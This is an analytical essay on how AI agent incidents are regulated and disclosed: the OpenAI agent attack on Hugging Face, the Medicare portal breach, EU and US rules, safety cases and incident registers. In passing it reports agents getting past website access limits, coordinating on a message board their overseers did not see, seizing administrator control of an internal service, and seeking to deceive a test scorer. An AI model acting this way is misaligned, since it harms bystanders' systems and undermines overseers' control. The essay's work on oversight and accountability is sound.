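Hugging Face had a large loss and knew who had caused it, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded with two requests rather than a lawsuit. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the full records of its agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. By late July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either.

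Delangue may have had practical reasons to ask instead of suing. A case could take years, and OpenAI's lawyers would want to examine Hugging Face's own security. Damages would probably cover the cost of repairs, which may be far less than $100 million, and a court would have little reason to order OpenAI to publish its records for every researcher. Hugging Face also depends on the goodwill of developers in the industry it shares with OpenAI.

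Delangue's description of the incident might also have weakened Hugging Face's case in court. He called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and "an unprecedented event", which supports his request for a large contribution to everyone's defences but also makes it easier for a defendant to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. The Next Web suggests that such a mistake would call for an apology instead of a fund, but in a negligence case it would be some of the best evidence for Hugging Face.

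Suing may not be worthwhile for smaller victims. A lawyer could easily cost the community centre more than the $10,000 it lost, and the owner of a hobby site may have lost only a few weekends. A developer could offer these victims a fixed payment without requiring them to prove that it was careless. This would cost the developer little and would require it to find out who they were.

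## Permission, inspection and disclosure

Victims can claim compensation only if they know who harmed them, and often only the tester knows. A public authority could require testers to inform victims, or check a live test before it starts. Currently, the developer of the choir's agent could probably run its week of open access without anyone's approval, even in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules on testing.

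### The gap in the European rules

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates products. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Live tests therefore seem to fall under the Act, but its detailed rules on such testing cover only high-risk systems.

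Suppose a company wants to test an agent that screens job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring, border control and several others. Under Article 60, the company must get the national authority's approval for a testing plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The test can last six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. The authority can inspect without warning, and the company is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

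Article 61 also requires the applicants' informed consent and allows them to withdraw at any time without giving a reason. But the Act defines a test's "subject" as a person who participates in it, so if the agent emails an applicant's former manager for a reference, the manager may not count as a subject.

Under Article 57, the company could instead join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system, sometimes in real conditions. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, but it still has to pay for damage to third parties. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce.

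Neither booking a hall nor testing hacking skills is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. A live test of a general-purpose agent may not meet the Act's definition of real-world testing, which covers testing a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it conforms with the Act. A developer that gives an agent open access to see what it does is not checking conformity. Article 2(8) exempts the test if it falls outside the definition, and Article 60 doesn't apply even if it falls inside, because the agent isn't high-risk. The developer therefore needs no approval under these articles, but data protection law and national hacking laws still apply.

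Article 55 of the Act sets separate duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". They must assess risks from developing a model as well as from using it, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A company that tests a released model and an unreleased one side by side, as OpenAI did in July, may therefore have to report serious incidents involving the released model but not the unreleased one.

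Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but probably not the deletion of a booking calendar. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The EU changed the timetable just before these rules were due to apply. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they delay the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Member states also have an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their national sandboxes.

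The amendments also widened real-world testing. Taylor Wessing explains that the original Act allowed it outside sandboxes only for systems that were high-risk because of their purpose. Companies can now also test AI in products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions. The rules for testing a recruitment agent will therefore apply more than a year before most of the requirements the test is meant to check. Neither change affects the choir's agent.

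### American reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law applies to models even before release.

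But few incidents are serious enough to count. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents did look for a way to deceive their test's scorer, so the state could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualified. Merely breaking into a small website would not qualify. The law doesn't require an independent audit, although large developers must publish how they use outside assessors.

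New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that a safety incident has occurred. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The act is modelled partly on California's law, so it will probably also cover unreleased models but exclude most small harms.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced systems through a government evaluation programme before releasing them. Congress had not passed the bill by 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.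 An auditor with full access might have found the warnings that OpenAI missed. But the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told the public about its safety tests with what happened, much as California is doing in its suit. It doesn't approve tests in advance, and such investigations often take years.

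### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got past the access limits on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information.

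Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
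| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident, which is partly understandable because it was searching the records of billions of runs. Its failure to tell the agency over the next 29 days is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew its agent had already used a weakness in a government website, and the agency couldn't fix the weakness without knowing about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He called its response "not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, according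 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that people at the company had treated the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The reporting address suits a researcher who has found a weakness without using it. OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had used one, so it should also have made sure that someone senior received the message.

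The government was also slow to tell the public. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is still open, because an announcement could attract attackers. That reason was much weaker once the agency had taken the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister announced the breach later that month.

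Kwon accepted at the hearing that Services Australia might never have known about the agent without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If a national agency with a round-the-clock security centre can miss an agent, the community centre has little chance of spotting one. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice for a government department, but the owner of a hobby site would be paying for a risk that somebody else created.

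OpenAI disclosed a later incident more quickly, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC. Anthropic said at the same hearing that it would notify the authorities within days. Both practices are voluntary. The Medicare incident probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

### Counting OpenAI's incidents

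OpenAI said on 1 October that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this figure covers notices sent by 26 September, so the total may be much higher. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

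The public had heard about far fewer cases. In mid-September, while the Medicare breach was still secret, a member of the Australian minister's staff noticed news reports that OpenAI had just disclosed six new incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose its agents' takeover of the German wiki, which became public because outside researchers found it.

None of these numbers shows how many incidents OpenAI has kept private. A single incident can affect several organisations, as the Hugging Face attack did, and the same organisation can be affected more than once. California's figure of more than 80 may include incidents that affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many incidents there were, how many affected outsiders and how many it has not yet described.

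OpenAI has good reasons not to publish everything immediately. A victim may not want its name in the news, and an early description could help attackers. According to news reports, OpenAI said it would make incidents public within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The weakness of this timetable is that OpenAI decides when an incident is "ready". eSecurity Planet observes that, without clearer standards, companies have considerable freedom to decide which behaviour the public can examine.

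Telling a website's owner may also not be enough. Fortune reports that agents left one user's access key for a crime-data service on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The university could remove the page, but the user also needed to know so she could replace the key.

### Approval before a test

Every live test could require approval from a regulator or an ethics board. The EU requires this for high-risk systems, and van de Poel's conditions for fair experiments include approval by a democratically legitimate body. A reviewer who asked which websites the agents would visit, and whether the owners had agreed, would have caught Trajectory Labs' plan to use Epoch AI's site without permission. The reviewer might also have questioned why AISI's agents needed the whole internet to download a few tools. Requiring approval would have done less to prevent the attack on Hugging Face,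 because OpenAI would have sincerely told the reviewer that its agents had no internet access.

The main drawback is delay. Irregular's deadlines are two or three days, so it could not wait 30 days before each set of evaluations. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving a type of test once, with fixed limits on what the agent can reach, and reviewing only tests that exceed them.

A bigger problem is that a developer can avoid an approval rule for tests by not testing. If it needed permission to try the choir's agent at five community centres but not to sell it to a million users, it would have a reason to launch without a trial. Requiring approval for tests therefore makes sense only if releasing the same agent is at least as hard as testing it.

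### Evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would see the alerts and transcripts as they appeared, instead of reading a company's account months later.

Outside evaluators might have caught OpenAI's mistake on 27 June, when it decided to let a run continue after staff had found its agents' message board. With no deadline to meet, they might have insisted on stopping. But OpenAI's own staff already knew about the board, so outsiders who knew but had no authority might have changed nothing. Evaluators would need the power to pause a run, or at least to take their concerns straight to the company's board of directors or a regulator.

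Evaluators who can read such material are scarce. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. A permanent team at each large developer would need several people and access to valuable secrets, and smaller companies might not be able to afford one.

It is also hard for evaluators to be independent when the company invites them. OpenAI set the terms of the July review, which according to Fortune left out a separate compromise of the company's own systems. Public funding would help, but public evaluators such as AISI have had incidents of their own. Those incidents are a good reason to apply the same limits to everyone who runs live tests, whether publicly or privately funded. They are a weaker reason to object to inspectors who only read another organisation's logs and check its containment, since that work doesn't require putting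 agents on the internet.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have used them for decades. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could write them for AI, and AISI has also promoted the idea.

For the choir agent's test bookings, the main claim might be that the agent can affect only the five centres that agreed. As evidence, the developer could record that every attempt to open other websites from the test machine failed. The developer would then list what could still go wrong. For example, the agent has a mailbox for booking confirmations, so the developer would have to show that the agent can't use it to write to strangers.

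This exercise would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake, because somebody would have had to support the claim that the agents had no internet access. It might also have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July. OpenAI would have had to explain in the safety case who took administrator control of an internal service a few days earlier, and finding out would have led it to the message board. For a small test, a safety case might be a page long and take an afternoon to write. For a long training run with thousands of agents, a team could need several weeks to write one, and would have to revise it whenever the model or the network changed.

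The most serious objection is that people may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. AI developers face the same temptation, especially when a release date is approaching. The best protection is probably to give the safety case to someone whose job is to find flaws in it, and to let that person delay the run.

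### A shared register of incidents

The last proposal has the widest support from companies. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome it. If the reports went into a register that other testers could read, those testers could learn from each accident and avoid harming bystanders in the same way.

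Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If other testers had learned of this through a register then, Anthropic and AISI could have checked their own tests about two months earlier. Anthropic might still have missed the April incident, but it could have found the open connection before some of the later incidents. A register alone would not have been enough for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI didn't know about it until August.

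Filing a report costs little, but finding the incidents to report may be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. Most testers have far less data. The choir's developer could search the records of 100 errands within a day if it had kept them.

A duty to report can also put companies that search their records carefully at a disadvantage. California's suit draws on incidents that OpenAI found and reported itself, and a competitor that never searched its records would have nothing to report. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. An AI register could offer developers the same protection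 from fines, as long as they also had to keep their logs and search them. Victims such as the community centre should still be able to claim compensation from developers, because otherwise they would bear the losses from incidents that everyone else learns from.

People other than developers should also be able to file reports. The moderator of the German wiki noticed the agents' posts on 2 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An entry in a public register that day would have been a useful warning, even though nobody yet knew whose agents they were.
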